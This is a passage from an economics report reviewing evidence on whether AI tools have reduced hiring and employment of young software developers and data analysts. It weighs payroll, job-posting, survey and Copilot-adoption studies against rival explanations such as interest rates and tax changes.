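Employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15 per cent for July 2025. The headline figure in earlier versions of the paper was 13 per cent and then, in November 2025, 16 per cent, but those figures came from a different method, so 13, 16 and 19 don't form a trend.

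The 19 per cent is a relative shortfall across all the exposed occupations, not the share of young programmers who have lost their jobs. Actual employment in those occupations fell by 11 per cent. The comparison can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group starts with 100 young people, and five who would have become developers become electricians instead. The groups now have 95 and 105 people, a shortfall of almost 10 per cent, although only five people changed direction. Employment across the whole age group fell by 2 per cent, because losses in the exposed occupations reduced it by about 6 per cent and growth elsewhere added about 4.

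Employment of people aged 35 to 49, by contrast, grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Across all ages, employment rose by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth and by 6 per cent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

### Software developers by age

The three researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates the payroll figures every month and tracks software developers separately. By its July 2026 update, employment since ChatGPT's release had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. The lab publishes these results as a chart, without a figure for each age group.

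The closest we have to a number for lost work is a fall of nearly 20 per cent in employment among developers aged 22 to 25 since 2024. Tech Times UK reported it, citing CNBC's coverage of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field. The article also gives a 16 per cent fall for young people across all exposed fields, which matches the headline figure from the payroll study in November 2025. The AI Index is therefore probably repeating the payroll study's results, and we shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation.

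Young workers in other occupations have lost work too. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from the data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 22-to-25-year-olds fell only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Removing technology firms reduced it to 16.6. The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom can't explain a gap that is nearly as large among receptionists, bookkeepers and customer service staff. Many of the office jobs a young programmer might move to are also shrinking for beginners.

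### Fewer hires, not more departures

A firm can end up with fewer young developers without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 40 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year ten of them turn 26 and six leave for other jobs, so the firm must hire 16 to stay at 40. If it hires only 11, it has 35 a year later, and the five people it would have hired are looking for work elsewhere.

Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears on a firm's payroll and a separation when a worker disappears from it, whether by dismissal or by choice. Since 2022, both rates have fallen across all ages and levels of exposure to AI. The fall in separations was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, which is not what we would expect if firms had been dismissing young people because of AI. But hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations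 fell further behind hiring in the least exposed.

The paper notes that when fewer people quit, a firm needs fewer replacements, so some of the fall in hiring would have happened anyway. But fewer quits alone would leave the number of young workers steady, and in the exposed occupations it fell. The totals could also hide some dismissals. The paper cites suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that layoffs have risen among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

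Programmers and data scientists who already have jobs have been safer than the headlines suggest, but those who need new ones are worse off. That includes experienced people who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, because hiring rates have fallen at every age.

### Where AI does the task

If AI caused the fall, the losses should be larger where people hand whole tasks to it. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their overall use of Claude and by their levels of automation and complementary use, as classified by the Anthropic Economic Index.

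Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with automation use one standard deviation above average (higher than in roughly five out of six occupations). The gap shrank with age, to about 4 points at 26 to 30 and 2 or less after that. Complementary use made no clear difference for young workers and was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. Newer conversation records, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results.

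This is the study's strongest sign that AI is involved, since the harm from higher interest rates or poor schooling during the pandemic wouldn't obviously vary with how people in an occupation use a chatbot. It is still indirect, because the index covers only one company's models and doesn't measure what employers did.

The fall is also steeper where people use Claude more. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest Claude use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. It fell by about 21 per cent in the western United States and 7 per cent in the South. But the West also has a large technology industry that cut back after the pandemic, so the regional differences don't clearly separate the effect of AI from the effect of those cuts.

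The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is written down and taught, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. They had an LLM score more than 7,500 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. After controlling for education, only the pattern for older workers remains significant.

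### Pay has hardly moved

Unlike hiring, base salaries have followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, at every age, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure.

For a time, young software developers' pay rose somewhat faster than their older colleagues', but employers may not have valued them more. Suppose a firm usually hires ten young developers, five at $80,000 and five at $120,000, for an average of $100,000. If it stops hiring the lower-paid five, the average rises to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest something like this as a possible explanation, along with a fall in the number of young people applying.

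The figures also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are a large part of pay in the most exposed, high-income jobs. A cut in developers' share awards would not affect the study's results. Firms rarely cut base salaries, so pay may respond later than hiring does.

### How much the controls change

The researchers call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to measure what AI caused. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what they control for. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records going back to 2018. It differs slightly from the 19 per cent because it compares only those two groups.

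| Control | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | 5.3 |
| All three together | −8 | 5.7 |

Interest rates are another possible explanation because they rose in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but controlling for them barely changes the results. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have low exposure to AI. However, the available measure of this sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly covers goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

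Controlling for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. Perhaps something else went wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and exposed occupations suffered because they employ a lot of graduates. Or perhaps AI is good at exactly what people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as a range. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare.

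With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The standard error is 5.7, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly −19 to +3 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate. This matters especially for programmers, most of whom have degrees. In occupations where at least 70 per cent of workers are graduates, employment declined overall and exposure to AI made less difference than in the main results.

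Comparing workers within the same firm weakens the result further. This removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a lost contract. In the August 2025 version of the paper, the comparison showed a fall of about 12 per cent for young workers in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the same test on data to June 2026 gives a fall of 5 per cent, which isn't significant. A looser version that includes more small firms gives about 7 per cent, which is significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has stayed at 11 to 13 per cent, but that group contains marketing managers, financial analysts and graphic designers. Software developers and programmers are in the top fifth, where this evidence is weakest.

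The timing also doesn't fit a simple AI explanation well. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers rose by about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020, when office workers kept their jobs more often than others. It has since fallen by about 30 points. It was back to its 2018–19 level by the time ChatGPT appeared, and is now about 17 points below it. A return to normal would explain the fall only until late 2022, so something else has been pushing the gap down since. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note from February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that with the firm controls the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

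### Do national surveys agree?

The payroll sample overrepresents manufacturing and large firms relative to the American economy, and it includes very few firms with under ten employees. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate, partly because the sample includes only firms that survived. If young developers have moved to new start-ups, they would be missing from the data.

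The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll sample. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew about 2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. The gap in the payroll sample was 13 points over the same period.

Most of this disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing far better than the less exposed. In professional services, information and finance, which includes software companies and many employers of data analysts, the gap between more and less exposed young workers is similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. The disagreement is therefore a good reason not to extend the 19 per cent to the whole economy, but it casts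 little doubt on the finding that young people in software firms have fared badly.

### Job advertisements by seniority

Job advertisements, which show what employers want to do next, give a more hopeful picture for software than payroll records do. According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, American software postings have risen by almost 15 per cent since February 2025, while postings overall have fallen by 7 per cent. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026, but over the past year they have generally regained the most.

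Despite the recovery, software job postings in June 2026 were still about 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level and would have to rise by another 38 per cent to return to it. Job postings overall were about level with February 2020.

In a separate analysis, the Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) used software to sort job advertisements by seniority, based on the responsibilities and training they describe. Staff checked a random sample by hand and found that about 95 per cent were sorted correctly.

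| Level | Typical experience | All postings, May 2026 | Software postings, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 to 1 years | 46% | 4.5% |
| Mid | 2 to 4 years | 40% | about 26% |
| Senior | 5 years or more | 14% | 69% |

Fewer than one in twenty software job advertisements are for beginners. This was nearly true before LLMs, since the entry-level share in technology fell by only a little over one percentage point between 2019 and 2025. The mid-level share fell by 7.7 points, and the senior share rose by 9. A 24-year-old with two years' experience counts as mid-level in the advertisement data and as early-career in the payroll study, so the two sources may cover some of the same people.

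Those changes in share, combined with the overall fall in software postings, suggest that employers now advertise roughly two-fifths fewer entry-level and mid-level software jobs than before the pandemic, and about a sixth fewer senior ones. This calculation is rough because it combines figures for technology and software from slightly different years, but the difference between senior and other jobs is large.

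The Indeed Hiring Lab also reports that senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and describes the rebound as concentrated in them. But senior roles make up about 69 per cent of all software postings, so their share of the increase was close to their overall share. The shift towards experienced staff seems to have happened mostly before the recovery, and the recovery hasn't reversed it.

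Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the increase, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47 per cent of software postings in April mentioned AI. Some of these jobs involve building AI products and others only require using AI tools, so the figures don't show how much of the new demand is for ordinary programming.

Rachitsky, who runs a job board, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, which suggests that the recovery may have slowed since the summer. Rachitsky also found that product managers, who decide what a product should do, were doing better. That would fit the idea that skill at deciding what to build is becoming scarcer than skill at building it. But Rachitsky tracks technology companies worldwide, while Indeed's figures cover American employers of all kinds, so both could be accurate even if they differ for the same month.

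Job advertisements are a weaker guide to employment than payroll records. An employer can post a job and hire nobody, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes this more common by making advertisements easier to write. Many firms also recruit graduates through universities and internships, and job sites might miss those openings. Where the two sources differ on beginners, the payroll records deserve more weight.

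### Graduates looking for a first job

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, we might expect unemployment among new graduates to rise. The Associated Press puts graduate unemployment in computing at about 7.1 per cent. To interpret that figure, we need to know which months it covers and how it compares with other subjects and earlier years.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), by Fairlie and Wu, uses the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. Fairlie and Wu think the summer of 2026 may be the first in which enough firms used AI for an effect to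 show.

They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching. Including them made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. Fairlie and Wu looked at graduates of all subjects, so higher unemployment in one subject might barely change the average. If one graduate in twenty had studied computing and unemployment among them rose by four percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 points. Unemployment surveys also count would-be developers who work in shops as employed, while the payroll study would show fewer young developers. Both results could be true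 if young people who can't find programming work are taking other jobs, which would also help explain why young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

### Data scientists and analysts

There is much less evidence about data scientists and analysts. The payroll study uses a 2010 list of occupations, and the government didn't create a category for data scientists until 2018, so ADP's records list them under other occupations. Some people who analyse data for a living are probably counted as market research analysts or computer systems analysts, which are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, or as financial analysts or management analysts, which are in the second most exposed fifth.

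All of these occupations are therefore in the group where young people's employment fell by 11 per cent. That figure combines dozens of occupations, so it doesn't show that employment fell for young analysts in particular. But only about 30 per cent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth gained young workers, so an analyst occupation that did would be in the minority.

The nature of analysts' work gives little reason to expect them to avoid job losses. The Stanford researchers score mathematics, programming and data analysis as codified knowledge, and persuading people and judging what matters in an unfamiliar situation as tacit knowledge. On this scale, a junior analyst who mainly writes queries resembles a junior programmer, while a data scientist who spends the day working out what a manager's question means has more in common with the older workers whose employment grew. But the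 scale describes averages across occupations, and nobody has yet tested it on these two groups of data workers separately.

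## How much of the fall in hiring did AI cause?

Young developers have lost out mainly because firms hire fewer of them, but payroll records can't show why, since they don't record which firms use AI. In 2022 the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, technology firms' pandemic hiring boom ended, and ChatGPT appeared in November, and any of these could have cut hiring. One way to isolate AI's effect is to compare hiring at firms that have adopted an AI tool with hiring in the same months at similar firms that haven't yet done so. Raymond and Dillon published the most careful comparison of this kind in November 2026. It tracks hiring from January 2021 to June 2025 at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ about 38 per cent of American programmers.

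### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Simply comparing firms that bought GitHub Copilot with firms that didn't gives contradictory evidence on whether AI destroys or creates jobs, because the eventual buyers had hired unusually many people in the 2021 boom. After ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring fell by 10 per cent relative to the other firms because it had further to fall. Their technical workforce nevertheless grew by 6.7 per cent relative to the others because the extra people were still on the payroll.

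Raymond and Dillon needed a reason for firms to adopt Copilot at different times that was unrelated to their hiring plans, and they found one in GitHub's sales calendar. The firms they studied all paid for GitHub's code-management service already when the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. About once a year, each firm's legal, security and purchasing staff met GitHub's salespeople to review the firm's contract. Developers at big firms usually can't install new software themselves, so the review was the easiest time to buy Copilot. A bank whose review fell in February 2023 got that chance nine months before one whose review fell in November, and both dates were set before Copilot went on sale.

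A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and it hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. Technical workers here include software, data, testing and security engineers, but not data scientists.

Most reviewed firms would have made the same decision about Copilot whatever the date, so the 7.6 per cent understates the fall in hiring at the fifth of firms that adopted it because of the review. Raymond and Dillon correct for this as Cui and colleagues did for individual developers, by dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. With the quarterly figures, this gives a fall of 29 per cent. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, and a fall of that size would reduce the number to about 39.

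The 7.6 per cent fall is only just distinguishable from zero, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 14 per cent. The interval for the 29 per cent estimate is wider, running from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise, because dividing one uncertain number by another adds uncertainty. The study is therefore better evidence that Copilot reduced hiring than of how large the reduction was.

The method also assumes that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. If firms set their recruitment budgets at about the same time as their reviews, the fall might have nothing to do with AI. But hiring of accountants didn't drop after a review, so these firms weren't freezing all office recruitment. Reviews before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring either. This second check is limited because it covers only the first two quarters after a review, and the fall in the main results appears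 mostly in the third and fourth.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and has an interest in the result, though it isn't obvious which result it would prefer. Some employers may like a tool that saves on recruitment, but a reputation for shutting out beginners is unlikely to help sales.

### Which jobs the firms stopped filling

Most of the fall in hiring was among beginners who mainly write code. Raymond and Dillon used an LLM to read descriptions of jobs that people started before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was coding, including testing, debugging and documenting code. The share was 47 per cent for software engineers, 36 for application developers, 33 for data engineers and 22 for testers. It was below 20 per cent for engineers working on infrastructure, security, systems or hardware design.

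Hiring fell clearly more only in posts that were both junior and coding-heavy. Coding-heavy roles as a whole didn't lose clearly more recruits than other technical roles, and junior posts as a whole didn't lose clearly more than experienced ones. At firms that a review prompted to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15 per cent, too uncertain a figure to distinguish from no change. The estimates imply that adoption cuts the share of junior technical recruits going into the four coding-heavy roles from 72 per cent, the level before Copilot, to 52 per cent.

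Junior hiring fell even though experiments with AI tools often find that novices gain the most speed. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior's coding usually comes in separate, well-specified pieces, which a senior colleague can now give to Copilot instead. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design decisions and responsibility for the system. The data can't confirm this explanation, because they show whom firms hired but not how firms divided the work. They also don't show whether Copilot had already saved time or managers only expected it to.

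The number of jobs for experienced engineers held up, but those jobs became harder to get. Among new recruits to experienced software posts, the time since their first degree rose by about 1.3 years, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms hired about 13 per cent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while internal appointments didn't clearly change. A developer with eight years' experience may therefore find it harder to move to another firm, even though AI hasn't reduced the number of senior posts.

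People already employed at these firms were safer. Separations didn't rise detectably, and the interval rules out an increase of more than about 12 per cent. Total technical headcount was 1.6 per cent lower after a year, a difference that isn't distinguishable from zero. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, so hiring 7.6 per cent fewer means about 16 fewer recruits a year, or 2 per cent of its technical staff. A fall in hiring can therefore matter a lot to applicants but barely change a firm's headcount. Raymond and Dillon add that fewer openings elsewhere could still weaken existing employees when they negotiate pay.

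Some firms might have used Copilot to move work to cheaper engineers abroad. Among the 4,509 firms with staff in India, technical hiring after a review fell by about 6 per cent in India and 3 per cent in the firm's home country. These estimates are too uncertain to compare, as the interval for India runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 36 per cent. The study found no sign of a shift to India but couldn't rule one out.

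### Other studies of firms that adopt AI

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using American résumés and job advertisements. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI because the firms hired more slowly, not because more people left. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger couldn't see which firms used the tools, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people with generative AI skills. An insurer that gave every employee a chatbot but never placed such an advertisement would count as a firm without AI.

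Denmark has some of the best data on this. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including software development. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows the same people to December 2024. Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of comparable non-users, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2 per cent. None of the eleven occupations showed a significant effect.

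The Danish result for young workers is the harder one to reconcile with an AI explanation. Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. The mix of people hired also changed no differently. If chatbots had caused the fall, we would expect it to be larger where people used them more.

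The comparison is imperfect because chatbots had spread almost everywhere. At workplaces that did nothing to promote them, about 40 per cent of workers had still used one for work, and 7 per cent used one daily. Daily use reached only 28 per cent at workplaces that encouraged it, paid for the tools and trained people. Of those who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which would also keep employment steady. A general chatbot in 2024 also did much less of a programmer's work than Copilot, which worked inside the code editor, so the Danish result applies more to office work in general than to programming.

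*AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports on a study by Facius and Iacono that used records going back to 2015. They found effects on young workers too small to distinguish from zero. They also saw a tendency suggesting that occupations exposed to AI may become harder for young people to enter, but said it was too early to tell.

Studies of Copilot disagree about the hiring of beginners. Baird and colleagues (2026) associate Copilot adoption with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Raymond and Dillon warn that eventual adopters were already growing faster than other firms before Copilot arrived, so comparing the two groups can make that growth look like an effect of AI. They avoid this problem by using contract dates, which is a good reason to give their result more weight than an association.

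### What government records add

In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used administrative records that match workers to employers, and grouped jobs by industry and state instead of by occupation. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately and appeared in most sectors.

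The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes the recovery to a fall in the number of young workers employed, which is the number hires are divided by. Firms that employ 100 young workers and hire 20 a quarter have a hiring rate of 20 per cent. If their young workforce shrinks to 85 and they hire only 17 a quarter, the rate is 20 per cent again, although the lost jobs haven't come back.

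An immediate drop is also slightly odd, because few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks. The drop might reflect managers' expectations or something else that happened at the same time. Tucker found some evidence that employment and hiring trends for young workers had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Earlier downturns show how much of the fall in hiring could happen without AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same test to three periods. For people aged 22 to 24, they measured how far employment in the industries now exposed to AI fell behind employment in other industries, then subtracted the same gap for people aged 35 to 44.

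| Period | Young workers' extra loss in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 18% |
| From 2021–22 to the end of 2025 | 16% |

LLMs can't explain the gaps in the first two rows. Firms in these industries evidently cut back on young people whenever business is bad, so the recent gap alone doesn't prove that AI is responsible. But in the earlier periods, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, whereas this time the older group's employment held up. The recent gap is also larger than is usual outside a downturn. Meng and Chen could neither attribute the gap to AI nor rule AI out.

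### Why finding no effect may not rule much out

Studies of the whole economy have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment. In 2025, Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT appeared. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that most of the shifts in the job mix were already under way in 2021. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

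These results are good evidence against mass unemployment from AI so far, but weak evidence about programmers. Software developers hold about 1 per cent of American jobs. If workers under 26 hold a tenth of those jobs, and a fifth of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by 0.02 per cent, which is too little for any survey of the whole economy to detect.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how many jobs in total AI could have replaced across all exposed occupations without the loss showing up in a comparison like the Budget Lab's. They started from surveys in which American workers reported how much they used AI and how much time it saved. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers used generative AI for 4 to 6 per cent of their working hours, and each hour of use saved about 0.36 of an hour.

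Their benchmark, which they call full conversion, assumes that employers turn every saved hour into lower employment. Their figures imply that people in the exposed occupations used AI for about 13 more hours in every hundred than people in the comparison group. If each hour of use saves 0.36 of an hour, the extra use saves about 4.6 hours in every hundred. Full conversion would therefore leave employment in the exposed occupations about 4.6 per cent behind the comparison group.

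Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the government's monthly household survey. Exposed occupations came out about 1 per cent ahead, but the interval ran from about 5 per cent behind to 8 per cent ahead, which includes a shortfall of 4.6 per cent. In their own units, the interval includes a response of up to 0.39 for each unit of AI time, and the response would be only 0.36 if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. The null result is therefore compatible both with AI having caused no job losses and with this full conversion.

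The survey would have shown a much larger loss, such as employment in exposed occupations falling 10 per cent behind. The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is thin and depends on assumptions that Meng and Chen can't check, mainly that workers' AI hours rise in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure. They also made several of their choices after seeing the results.

In a separate calculation, the Danish data were more informative. If all the job losses fell on young workers and everyone saved time at the average rate, at most about 35 per cent of the time saved in Denmark could have turned into lost jobs. This leaves room for some job losses, but it counts against the idea that Danish employers had quickly turned the time saved by chatbots into smaller workforces by the end of 2024.

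Economy-wide studies that find no effect don't contradict Raymond and Dillon. Even at the firms they studied, the fall in hiring had no detectable effect on total headcount after a year, so a survey of total employment could miss a serious loss of openings for beginners for some time.

### Dividing up the fall

The firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample hired 39 technical workers a quarter on average in 2024, down from 55 in 2022. This 29 per cent fall happens to equal the estimated effect of Copilot, but it includes everything that affected hiring over those two years, at firms with and without Copilot. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions.

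| Firms whose hiring Copilot is assumed to have reduced | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, by the average effect of a contract review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only adopters that a review prompted | 3.0 | 19% |
| All adopters, by the same percentage | 8.1 | 51% |

The 10 per cent figure is probably too low, because it leaves out firms that would have bought Copilot regardless of when their review took place. The 51 per cent figure is based on the assumption that those firms cut hiring as much as firms whose decision depended on the timing. They might have cut it more, because they found more uses for the tool, or less, because they started with an earlier and weaker version. If the estimated 29 per cent effect on adopters is about right, it seems reasonable to attribute between a fifth and a half of the fall in hiring to AI. But that estimate is so uncertain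 that the true share could lie well outside this range.

Raymond and Dillon conclude that general conditions explain at least half of the fall. This is supported by the hiring rate at firms that never bought Copilot during the study, which fell by a third, from 2.7 per cent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. AI may have contributed to that drop too, for example if managers delayed recruitment because they expected AI to improve.

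### Interest rates, the hiring boom and tax rules

Higher interest rates probably started the fall in hiring. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a software project that will bring in $1.2 million after three years. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, that income is worth about $1.13 million today, so the project makes sense. At 7 per cent it is worth about $980,000, and the firm is better off not hiring the developers. Technical hiring in Raymond and Dillon's sample started to fall in March 2022, the month of the first rate rise and ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI also began to decline after that rise but before ChatGPT's release.

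Interest rates are less likely to explain most of what followed. Tucker estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, but found no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring at the most exposed firms. In the Stanford payroll study, controlling for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the gap, although the measure of sensitivity was poor for software.

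Over-hiring during the pandemic is an especially plausible cause of the fall in hiring at technology firms. The monthly technical hiring rate in Raymond and Dillon's sample rose from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent during 2021. A company that recruits two years' worth of developers in one year needs few new ones the next, even if nothing else changes. But this effect should fade as the extra people leave, so it explains a slump in 2023 better than one that continues in 2026.

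A good test of AI's role is whether exposed occupations were already losing young workers before ChatGPT. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found no evidence that they were, or that the pandemic had left a lasting gap between more and less exposed occupations by late 2022. The estimated fall still depends on the starting date, because a comparison that begins during the pandemic also counts the later recovery of young people's jobs in less exposed occupations. Measuring from 2022 roughly halved the estimate.

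The third rival explanation is a change in American tax law. From 2022, firms could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, and had to spread it over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 that it had already spent. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025, just after Raymond and Dillon's data end. They name the tax change as a possible cause but can't measure its share. It gave firms a reason to hire fewer developers of every age, so it doesn't explain why beginners suffered most, and it can't explain the fall among young workers in Denmark.

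Studies that rely on exposure scores are vulnerable to all of these explanations, and to others. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that exposed occupations may also differ from others in how easily they can be done from home, how much tariffs affect them and how much they depend on immigrant workers. SIEPR adds that remote work can slow learning on the job, which makes beginners less valuable to an employer. Raymond and Dillon's design avoids most of these problems, because a rate rise or a new tax rule affects a firm regardless of when its contract review falls. Those forces can account for much of the overall decline, but they don't readily explain why hiring fell further at firms whose reviews came earlier.

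That study covers older tools, because its data end before the business versions of Claude Code and Cursor appeared. Coding agents might reduce hiring more than Copilot did, or start to affect experienced engineers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found its largest falls for young workers in the periods that end in 2026, but two quarters of data can't separate the effect of agents from other changes early that year. Firms review their software contracts every year, so researchers could use the same method to measure how agents affect hiring.

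## How do jobs end when employers adopt AI, and what protects the worker?

Separations didn't detectably rise on average at the firms in the Copilot study, but a few companies could still have made large cuts. The average also leaves out people who work for a firm without being its employees. A practitioner can lose work when an employer dismisses them, a client doesn't renew their contract, or the small freelance orders they depend on stop arriving.

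### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The usual figure for dismissals comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it totals the job cuts American employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports 121,401 cuts blamed on AI from January to October, against 54,836 in all of 2025. November added 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), bringing the 2026 total through November to 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts and less than one American job in a thousand.

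The total covers every industry and occupation, and no government agency counts how many of the jobs were programmers'. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of the year, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). That is 16 per cent more than a year earlier, while cuts across the economy fell by 41 per cent. But the technology companies' cuts also include recruiters, salespeople and support staff.

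The monthly figures jump around because a few large announcements dominate them. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and then sixteen times as many in November. Much of November's rise may come from Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, which said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Challenger usually assigns cuts to the state where a company has its headquarters, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790. If that explanation is right, a large part of the month's AI total comes from a four-year plan to cut factory and warehouse jobs.

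CME Group (2026) says the count of job cuts draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and it advises caution partly because the count combines cuts planned for different dates. Employers themselves give the reasons for the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers en masse.

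Employers have good reason to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, because investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. When a company attributes cuts to AI, software may have taken over the work, or the company may be cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that money for jobs was moving to AI whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs.

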